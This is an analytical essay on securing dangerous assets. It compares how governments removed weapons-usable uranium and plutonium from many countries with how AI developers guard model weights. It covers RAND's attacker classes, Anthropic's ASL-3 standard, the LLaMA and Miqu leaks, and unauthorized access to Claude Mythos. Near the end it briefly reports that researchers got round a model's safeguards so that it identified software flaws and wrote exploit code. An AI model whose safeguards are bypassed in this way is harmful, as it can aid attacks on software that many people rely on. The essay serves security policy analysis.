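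The political scientists Christopher McIntosh and Ian Storey extend the argument to terrorist groups that already have a nuclear weapon, and question the common assumption that such a group would detonate it. A group with only one bomb would lose its most valuable possession by detonating it, and would invite an overwhelming response. It might gain more from threatening to use the bomb, hinting that it has one, or keeping it in reserve.

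A radiological case offers some support. In 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a package of radioactive caesium and explosives in a Moscow park. He said he wanted to show that his side could carry out such an attack. The material could have frightened a city, and he chose to use it as a warning. However, a small radioactive package is a much less tempting weapon than a nuclear bomb.

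Aum is the obvious counterexample, because its leader wanted a catastrophe and the group used sarin within about a year of producing it. The National Academies expect deterrence to work poorly on such millenarian groups, which believe that a cataclysm will transform or cleanse the world. They also put al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the American neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen in this category. In *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2008) told the US Senate that a small set of terrorists clearly want nuclear weapons.

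Lack of intent therefore probably explains why so few groups have tried, but it cannot explain why Aum and al-Qaeda failed. It is also the least dependable protection, because one new group with the right beliefs and enough money could remove it. A government can inspect its own storage sites, but it has few ways to notice such a group early.

### What the absence of attacks can show

All three explanations predict few or no attacks, so the absence of attacks cannot distinguish between them. It also does not rule out some alarming estimates. If Bunn's illustrative numbers had been correct and constant, the chance of twenty years without an attack would have been about 50 per cent. If the risk had been only 1 per cent per decade, that chance would have been 98 per cent. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

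Allison's estimate has held up somewhat less well. If the risk were 50 per cent per decade, the chance of twenty years without an attack would be 25 per cent. But he was describing the course governments were on in 2004, and they have since secured or removed a good deal of nuclear material. The absence of an attack could mean that he was wrong, or that people acted on warnings like his.

Known attempts are too few to be much more informative. If there were six, each with a 39 per cent chance of success, all six would still fail about one time in twenty. Nobody thinks the chance was that high, but that judgment is based mostly on how the attempts went and very little on how many failed.

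The details of failed attempts are more useful. If groups fail mainly because they are denied nuclear material, they should fail while looking for it and do better where security is poor. If they fail mainly because a weapon is hard to build, investigators should sometimes find a group that has enough material but cannot turn it into a weapon. If the main reason is lack of intent, there should be records of leaders who considered nuclear weapons and dropped the idea, or who had a weapon and decided not to use it. Captured documents, interrogations and the histories of stolen material could help distinguish these explanations, though governments keep much of this evidence secret.

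The public record partly supports the view that terrorists have not built a nuclear weapon because they were denied fissile material, since both Aum and al-Qaeda failed to obtain it. But no terrorist group is known to have obtained enough for a bomb even when Soviet security collapsed, probably because there were so few serious buyers.

No group is known to have had enough nuclear material and failed to build a weapon. So estimates of how hard it would be to build one from that material, including Bunn's 40 per cent and Mueller's much longer odds, rest on expert judgement alone.

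## Removing weapons-usable material from countries that held it

If Bunn is right that the worst-guarded site largely sets the risk for everyone, a government can lower the risk by guarding that site better or by emptying it. Guards have to be paid every month, which the Kurchatov Institute could not do in 1998. An emptied site needs no guards, so it stays safe even if the government goes bankrupt or falls. Since the early 1990s, the United States and Russia have taken in weapons-usable material from dozens of countries, most of which had little use for it.

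### The count of countries

NTI counts a country as a holder if it has at least one kilogram of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The usual estimate for the early 1990s is about fifty countries, but it predates NTI's own count. NTI counted 32 in its first index, in 2012, and 25 in 2014, after seven countries had shipped out all or most of their stocks. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists the seven as Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam. NTI (2023) put the number at 22, and it is unchanged in the 2026 edition.

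The count shows how many governments have to protect such material from theft, but it is a poor measure of how much there is to steal. Russia and the United States together hold 79 per cent of the world total, according to NTI (2026), but are only two of the 22 countries. A country with one guarded vault also counts the same as one with dozens of sites.

### Converting reactors and diluting the fuel

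Many of the countries that left the list had held the material as fuel for research reactors. The United States and the Soviet Union supplied these reactors and their fuel to friendly countries during the Cold War. Highly enriched uranium suited the reactors because it let a small core produce an intense supply of neutrons for experiments. In an early report, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) counted more than a hundred civil locations that used such fuel, which together used enough for about a thousand Hiroshima-type bombs.

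The first step in removing the material is to convert the reactor to fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent. A kilogram of uranium contains 900 grams of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment, but only 197.5 grams at 19.75 per cent. To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in the core, the new fuel must contain about 4.6 times as much uranium in the same space. Engineers had to develop denser fuels, and some operators resisted conversion because they feared their experiments would suffer.

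The old fuel then goes back to the country that supplied it, usually in heavy shielded casks because used fuel is radioactive. The supplier can dilute the uranium by mixing it with natural uranium, which contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. For each kilogram enriched to 90 per cent, the amount needed is:

kilograms of natural uranium = (90 − target enrichment) / (target enrichment − 0.7)

Diluting 1 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium to 4.5 per cent, for power station fuel, takes about 22.5 kg of natural uranium. Diluting it to 19.75 per cent, for research reactor fuel, takes about 3.7 kg. Only an enrichment plant could reverse the dilution, and no terrorist group is thought capable of building one.

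Plutonium is harder to dispose of because there is no natural plutonium to dilute it with. Sweden, Belgium, Italy, Germany, Japan and Switzerland sent some of their plutonium to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina between 2009 and 2016. The site's contractor mixes such plutonium with a substance that makes it difficult to extract chemically. The plutonium does not change, so someone with the right chemical plant could in principle recover it.

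### Project Sapphire, 1994

The largest early removal involved submarine fuel. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, had made highly enriched uranium fuel for a secret Soviet submarine project. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, the project ended in 1981 and the leftover uranium stayed at the plant. After the Soviet collapse, orders from Russia stopped and Ulba's workers went unpaid for months.

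According to *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022), Kazakhstan was preparing in 1993 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. It would have to open its plants to IAEA inspectors, so officials first checked what was in them and found the uranium at Ulba. The government had no use for it and decided to offer it to the United States.

Kazakhstan made the offer informally. In September 1993 the director of the Ulba plant, Vitalii Mette, met an American diplomat, Andy Weber, in the office of a hunting equipment company. Mette told him about the uranium but not how much there was or how enriched it was. In December a messenger brought Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos."

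The State Department asked for more information and then let the matter rest for a month. In March 1994 Weber and an engineer from Oak Ridge saw the uranium and took samples, which confirmed the enrichment. Some officials in Washington wanted Russia to take it back, which would have spared the United States the legal and financial trouble, but Russia wasn't interested. Kassenova says it remains unclear whether Russia's senior nuclear officials had forgotten about the stock.

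The State Department paid Ulba for the uranium. Part of the compensation was aid for medical facilities at the plant and in the region around the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Kazakhstan also received patrol vehicles, computers, and equipment for guarding and accounting for its remaining nuclear material.

The National Security Archive (2014), a Washington research institute that published the declassified records, reports that 31 Americans packed the uranium into 448 shipping containers. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November. Trucks took the containers to the airport at night over black ice, and Weber worried that one would slide into the Irtysh river. US military transport planes flew the uranium to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, and trucks took it on to Y-12 for dilution. Three peace activists broke into the same complex in 2012.

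NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives the amount of uranium as 581 kg. At 90 per cent enrichment, that is about 21 significant quantities, far more than all the known thefts of the 1990s combined.

The operation had security problems. Kassenova quotes a military report of civilian team members discussing classified details in the hotel lobby and on open telephone lines. A thief who had learned of the plan would have found the uranium already packed for transport. That risk lasted a few weeks, but leaving the uranium at Ulba would have meant relying indefinitely on a nearly bankrupt plant to guard it.

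Transitions' *The Changing Nuclear Threat* adds that the team removed more uranium than the declared inventory listed, and found empty canisters with Tehran addresses. The canisters don't show that Iran received any uranium. But if some of the plant's uranium was missing from its records, a theft could also have gone unnoticed.

### Why governments agreed

Kazakhstan gave up its uranium because it had decided against nuclear weapons, could not afford to guard the material well and wanted good relations with the United States. Other governments had similar reasons. Old reactor fuel costs money to store and guard, and a country whose reactor has closed gets no benefit from keeping it. A government whose reactor was still running needed replacement fuel, so the supplier often provided low-enriched fuel or paid to convert the reactor.

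In return for giving up its highly enriched uranium, Ukraine negotiated for fuel and a new American-funded research facility in Kharkiv. The last of the uranium left in March 2012. Some of it had been held at the Kharkiv institute that hosts the new facility. Russian forces shelled the site in 2022, and no guard force could have guaranteed the uranium's protection through that war.

Presidents rarely spend time on a few kilograms of old fuel, so removals could wait years for a signature or a transport contract. President Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits in Washington in 2010, and heads of government met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. The summits helped because leaders wanted something to announce when they arrived, and a completed removal was easy to explain. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) also credits the summits with raising the status of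 the IAEA's nuclear security office and increasing its funding.

The timing of the removals fits this explanation. The number of holders fell by seven between the 2012 and 2014 indexes, by only three in the next nine years, and not at all between 2023 and 2026. But the easiest cases probably went first, so progress would have slowed somewhat even with more summits. Roecker thinks attention to nuclear security is at its lowest point in decades.

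### Countries that refused and countries nobody asked

Belarus promised in December 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium. It suspended the arrangement in 2011, after the United States imposed new sanctions over the Belarusian government's treatment of the political opposition. The uranium had little practical value to Belarus, but American interest in it gave the government something to bargain with.

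South Africa kept the uranium from its dismantled weapons despite repeated American requests to give it up, even after the break-in at Pelindaba. Its government argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed it to keep the material under inspection and use it for peaceful purposes, such as making medical isotopes. It also objected to pressure from countries that kept thousands of warheads. That objection has some merit, since South Africa had given up its entire arsenal. But accepting it would not make the storeroom at Pelindaba safer, and South Africa had already shown that it could run its research reactor on low-enriched fuel.

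Removal requires the consent of the country holding the material, so it is least useful when relations with that country are worst. Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium weighs about three quarters as much as the Ulba stock, and Iran has not even let inspectors check it since the attacks of June 2025.

The summits did not ask the largest holders to give up their stocks. About 1,100 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are in weapons or available for weapons programmes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Asking Russia or the United States to ship out its share would have amounted to asking it to disarm. Rohlfing said in 2014 that many states saw even the security of their material as a purely sovereign matter.

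Military needs explain much less of the plutonium stockpile. The panel estimates that only 140 of the world's 570 tonnes of separated plutonium are in weapons or available for them. Most of the rest exists because a few countries that reprocess spent fuel have separated plutonium faster than they have used it.

The large holders did agree to reduce their surplus. In January 1994 Russia signed a contract to sell the United States 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled warheads, which became power station fuel over the next 20 years. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) says that it and its predecessors have removed or confirmed the disposal of just over 7,350 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries since 1996. The Russian deal covered nearly seventy times as much material but did not reduce the number of countries that held such material.

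Those 7,350 kg still mattered more than their weight suggests, because a bomb would need only a small part of that material and some of it came from reactors with very little protection. But no terrorist group is known to have tried to steal material from these reactors, so nobody can say how many attacks the removals prevented.

### Removals and reversals in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 the NNSA announced that it had removed the last highly enriched uranium from Venezuela. Asianet Newsable's *US successfully removes all highly enriched uranium from Venezuela* reports that the fuel weighed 13.5 kg and came from the RV-1 research reactor, where research had ended in 1991. A British ship carried it to the United States, where the Savannah River Site will process it into fuel for new reactors.

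The team removed the uranium less than six weeks after its first visit to the site, which was more than two years ahead of plan according to dpa-AFX's *US Removes Highly Enriched Uranium From Venezuela's Closed Reactor* (2026). The fuel had been surplus for 35 years, so the main obstacle had not been technical. Fox News' *US removes all enriched uranium from Venezuela reactor, ships materials to SC* notes that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Few people would want to repeat that method, but the new government wanted better relations with Washington and cooperated quickly.

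Governments have abandoned other programmes. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025. In May 2025 the United States cancelled its own programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium. The Department of Energy is now negotiating with five companies that may turn nearly 20 tonnes of it, or almost 2,500 significant quantities, into reactor fuel or use it for research. Moving the plutonium to private firms could add sites and employees to check, even though the number of countries holding such material would stay the same.

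The stock of civil plutonium is also growing. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the declared total at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier.

| Owner | Civil plutonium, end of 2024 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 tonnes | none |
| France | 99.25 tonnes | up 3 tonnes |
| Russia | 66.1 tonnes | up 1.2 tonnes |
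| United States | 49.4 tonnes | up about 0.4 tonnes |
| Japan | 44.4 tonnes | down 0.1 tonnes |

At that rate, civil stocks grow as much in eighteen months as the NNSA's programme has dealt with in thirty years. France and Britain guard their plutonium far better than most research reactor operators guarded their fuel, so a tonne of it is less exposed to theft. China has not declared its civil stock since 2016.

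Many designers of new power reactors want to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. Existing power stations mostly use fuel below 5 per cent. Centrus Energy plans to produce 12 tonnes of HALEU a year in Ohio, and Urenco plans to produce up to 27 tonnes a year at Capenhurst in England from 2031. If enriched to just under 20 per cent, the two plants' combined annual output would contain about a hundred significant quantities by the IAEA's figure for low-enriched uranium.

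Converted research reactors also use HALEU, which made them safer but would make power station fuel more sensitive. A thief would still need an enrichment plant to turn HALEU into weapons-grade material, so it is more of a concern when a government has it. Roecker says HALEU will need stronger security than ordinary reactor fuel.

China is using highly enriched uranium in new power reactors. Zhang (2026) reports that Russia supplied such fuel for the first of two Chinese breeder reactors, which are designed to produce plutonium as they run. The second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026, and an industry source told him it also uses Russian highly enriched fuel.

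## Security levels for model weights that name the attacker

Governments could remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors because hardly anyone still needed it. A developer can't do the same with model weights, which have to be on servers whenever a customer uses the model. The developer has to guard them instead, and the cost depends heavily on which attackers it wants to stop.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

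In 2024 RAND proposed a common way to describe those attackers. It ranks attacks by operational capacity, meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
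| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | up to $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | up to $1 million | leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | a year | up to $10 million | many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | years | up to $1 billion | the most capable states, for their top priorities |

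The table understates the gap between OC3 and OC4, because a state also has legal cover, existing infrastructure and the power to intercept communications. RAND thinks the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so one of these states could attack an AI developer at this level without making the attack a national priority.

The classes rank attackers by capability, unlike 10 CFR 50.13. By RAND's definitions, a small country's intelligence service that can spare only ten people and $1 million belongs in OC3, and a terrorist group with enough help from a government could reach OC4. For most attackers, though, the boundary between OC3 and OC4 also separates non-state actors from states.

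### What the security levels promise

RAND matches a security level to each class. A system at SL1 should stop OC1 attacks, one at SL2 should also stop OC2 attacks, and so on up to SL5. SL1 to SL3 therefore cover non-state attackers, and a developer needs SL4 or SL5 only against states.

Keeping weights from non-state actors requires all of SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A standard that stopped only outsiders would not have prevented the insider thefts at Podolsk and Andreeva Guba.

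The definitions become more cautious as the attackers get stronger. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. Even "likely" may not be enough when many groups try. Suppose a developer has a 95 per cent chance of defeating any one gang, and twenty gangs attack it independently:

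chance that at least one gang succeeds = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

To set the levels, RAND asked experts how feasible 38 kinds of attack were for each class of attacker. The experts judged eight kinds to be probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. States therefore have some methods of their own, but much of their advantage probably lies in using familiar methods more reliably.

The experts mostly agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, tiered denial is the best anyone can do. It is unnecessary if the first group is right, because a developer that keeps out gangs will also keep out states.

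RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It also said that the levels are meant to inform a company's security team, not to serve as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that the team may have good reasons to do things differently.

A developer cannot claim SL3 for a model just because its main servers meet that level. RAND warns that a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy. If a developer at SL3 gives the weights to a partner at SL1, a hobbyist may be able to steal them from the partner.

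Someone could steal a developer's methods instead of its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five parallel security levels for these methods, which can leak in a short conversation. They think companies can probably reach level 3 without changing drastically, but that levels 4 and 5 would reshape how companies work. A terrorist group could do little with a new training method without the computers and engineers to use it, just as it could have done little with Khan's centrifuge drawings. Cheaper techniques for improving a finished model are more of a concern, because a small team could apply them to an open-weight model.

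### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requires stronger protection for a model that reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), since revised several times, ranks these protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale separate from RAND's. ASL-2 security defends against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights, and Anthropic describes ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers".

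Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this was a precaution, because the company had not yet determined whether the model needed it. The relevant threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education.

That threshold helps explain why the standard concentrates on non-state thieves. A government with its own weapons scientists would gain much less from such a model than an untrained group. In March 2025 Anthropic added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Many governments would have reason to steal a model that reached it, so a standard designed to stop non-state thieves would no longer be adequate.

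ASL-3 also excludes some insiders from the attackers it is meant to stop. Until May 2025, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic called this a minor revision, but a sophisticated insider need not have any connection to a state. The change therefore excluded some non-state thieves from a standard meant to stop such thieves. Smirnov, the Podolsk thief, might well have counted as a sophisticated insider. RAND's SL3 does include insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, so the two standards cover different people despite their similar names.

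The exclusion has a reasonable defence. An expert who works with the weights every day is very hard to stop without slowing everyone's work, and a company that admits this is more useful to outsiders than one that overpromises. Anthropic also adopted measures that make insider theft harder, such as requiring two people to authorise some actions.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version requires the company to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic said at the time that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that it had been improving the protections since 2025.

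Two later amendments affect how far outsiders can rely on the policy. In early April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it, but this does not commit it to pausing. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These reviews are useful, but they do not test whether someone can steal the weights.

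### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic takes some credit for this. RAND found in 2024 that such frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a developer should withstand. But the frameworks did not yet have concrete plans for security measures, which was one reason RAND wrote its benchmarks.

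A year later, developers' frameworks still differed on how to assess a model's capabilities, when to add security and which controls to use, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of government, industry and RAND guidance. Google strengthened its security after it found that a Gemini model was close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks.

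Other developers disclosed less or doubted that strong security was necessary. In 2023, Meta's then chief AI scientist called fears that advanced AI threatens society "preposterously ridiculous". These differences matter because a criminal gang may not care whose frontier model it gets, so the developer with the poorest security becomes the weak link.

### How secure the weights are in practice

Outsiders have very little evidence of how well any developer meets its own standard. In her 30 May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4 and some were still much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028.

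She stressed that none of this was public and that the estimate was her own. Her work gave her contact with the companies, but also a reason to emphasise how much remained to be done. She also said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, which RAND's benchmark rules out from SL2 upwards. If that was true of a developer, it had not fully met SL2, regardless of its published policy.

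Thiergart gave this estimate eight days after Anthropic announced ASL-3, and she did not name the companies at each level. Nobody outside the companies could check either account, but both could be right, since Anthropic may have been ahead of the average and its standard leaves out attackers that SL3 includes.

She also mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. He did not take weights, but the case shows that an insider could get a large amount of valuable material out of a company with a strong reputation for security.

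### What makes a standard enforceable

Mitch and colleagues studied how US authorities and industry groups get private organisations to protect nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid, health records and other sensitive assets. They concluded that this requires an overseer with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for those that don't comply. Of these, a voluntary standard like ASL-3 mainly provides the requirements.

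The nuclear regime has all four. The NRC makes plant operators report performance data and security incidents, and it focuses inspections on those with repeated or serious problems. It can also suspend or revoke the licence a company needs to run a nuclear plant. AI developers hold no comparable licence that a US agency could revoke. The NRC also sets the design basis threat, whereas Anthropic could change its own list of attackers shortly before a launch.

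Independent checks seem to find many failures that self-assessment misses. US health regulators at first relied mostly on organisations to assess themselves, and found widespread failures once they began to audit a sample. The Defense Department let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules until audits in 2019 found that many controls were missing or inconsistent. It now requires outside assessments for many contracts. These organisations had legal or contractual duties, so a developer's unaudited statement about a voluntary standard deserves at least as much caution.

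Regulators can also lack legal authority or lose it. For years, some electricity companies did not fully follow the industry's voluntary reliability standards, even though a failure at one company could cause blackouts elsewhere. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The law behind the security rules for chemical plants expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

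For AI, Mitch and colleagues set out several options. In the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to register them, submit security plans and accept inspections and government penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The regulator could fine a developer or suspend its operations. Alternatively, the government could buy only from developers that meet its standard, or the industry could certify its own members. Companies could opt out of either of these. Inspecting the few frontier developers should be easier than inspecting health care, where regulators oversee more than a million organisations.

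Strict rules would also cost the most and could favour large companies over small ones. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which existing regime produces the best security, because little public data shows how well the regulated organisations perform. Their study supports the claim that unchecked promises fail more strongly than it supports any particular form of regulation.

### Whether a partial standard is worth having

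The main argument for a standard that stops only non-state attackers is that developers can meet it fairly soon. Anthropic says it already has, while SL5 may take years and require government help. There are also far more criminals and discontented employees than states capable of an OC5 operation, so keeping them out stops most potential thieves. A developer that later decides to defend against states can build on this work, because SL4 and SL5 include all the measures from the levels below.

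However, SL3 may become harder to maintain as attackers get better tools. Thiergart noted that someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model that is now old, to find a previously unknown security flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. If AI lets ten people do what once took a hundred, a gang with an OC3 budget could carry out an OC4 attack. The developer would have to keep improving its security just to stop the same gangs.

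A partial standard can also give false comfort, because a state that steals the weights may pass them on or fail to guard them. As an invented example, suppose non-state thieves have a 30 per cent chance of taking the weights directly without the standard and a 5 per cent chance under SL3, while a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing them either way. The overall chance that non-state actors get the weights then depends heavily on what the state does with them.

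| Chance that a state's stolen copy reaches a non-state actor | Chance that a non-state actor gets the weights without SL3 | With SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 30 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 37 per cent | about 15 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 58 per cent | 43 per cent |

SL3 lowers the risk in every row. It removes most of the risk if the state guards its copy of the weights well, but only about a quarter if the state is careless or generous with it. A developer can measure and improve its own security, but it has almost no way to find out which kind of state has its weights, or whether any state does.

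## Models restricted to a limited circle: LLaMA, Miqu and Claude Mythos

A developer can decide how many other organisations receive a copy of its weights, though it can't control what a thief does with a stolen copy. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. The French company Mistral gave an early model, later known as Miqu, to a few customers. Soon anyone could download both models for free. In 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use its Claude Mythos models, without sending them the weights.

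### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a set of four language models. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that LLaMA matched or beat much larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, on standard tests. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, government officials and members of civil society could also get access.

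About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent lets people who have a file pass pieces of it directly to one another, so no central website has to store it. The approved researchers could download complete copies, so the leak did not require a break-in at Meta. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

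A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass the approval process, but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. On 20 March the company sent the code-sharing website GitHub a copyright complaint about a project that helped people download LLaMA. A note on Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) records that GitHub acted against the project and all its copies, 403 in total.

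GitHub could do this because it controlled its own site and had to respect copyright law. No company has that control over BitTorrent, and a copyright notice would do little to stop a criminal who already has the file. Meta also had no way to list everyone who had downloaded LLaMA, so it could never have confirmed that every copy had been deleted.

The size of the original circle was still unclear that June, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. Their letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. The number matters because even a small risk from each member adds up. As an invented example, suppose each of n members has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the file:

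chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with 10 members, 39 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200.

The senators also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers send queries. They conceded that some research is harder to do with a closed model than with access to the full one.

LLaMA is not a good test of how well a determined developer could protect weights it shares. According to the senators, Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, and in July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. Meta had less reason to be strict about access than a company that thinks its model could help someone build a weapon.

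### Miqu, 2024

Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, on most tests.

Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". Although this circle was small, the model's security depended on how each customer checked its staff as well as on how Mistral checked its own, and one customer turned out to be the weak link.

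The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored its numbers less precisely so that the model could run on cheaper computers. In *Might consider attribution*, the discussion attached to the leaked files, one user claimed to run the model on a server rented for $30 a month. The copy also had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer work out whose copy leaked. The watermark might deter a customer's employee who expects to be identified, but it does not stop anyone else from running the file.

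Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model. Mistral had little reason to press harder, because it regarded the model as old and was already working on better ones. A takedown would have achieved little anyway, since users had downloaded the files and were making new versions.

### Open releases since the leaks

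Neither leak gives criminals much today, because anyone can legally download far stronger models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. The Chinese developer DeepSeek narrowed the gap in 2025. By July of that year, Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

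Özcan and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall a published model and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. Licence terms cannot replace control of the weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway. Developers also have no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish, so one company may release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

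### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access only to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

When Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, subject to security requirements, which would bring the total to about 200. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

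Glasswing members do not hold the model's weights, so an employee could not post them as Miqu's leaker did. The employee could still share a login or pass on the model's outputs.

Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes them as a small group in a private online forum who then used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly still had access about two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread further.

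The forum users gained access through a contractor, much as Miqu leaked through a customer. But they used the model and are not known to have obtained its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found the accounts involved. Still, outsiders had used the model for two weeks before the press reported it, which reflects badly on Anthropic's control over who had access.

### The June 2026 export-control order

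On 9 June, Anthropic released two products based on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both products for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

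Anthropic objected that this was a narrow problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warned that the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later found in tests that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and one of them was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but if it is right, the order cut off a monitored model while people could still do the same thing with an unmonitored one.

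The order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. In principle, an American criminal could keep using Fable 5 while a hospital in France could not. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it.

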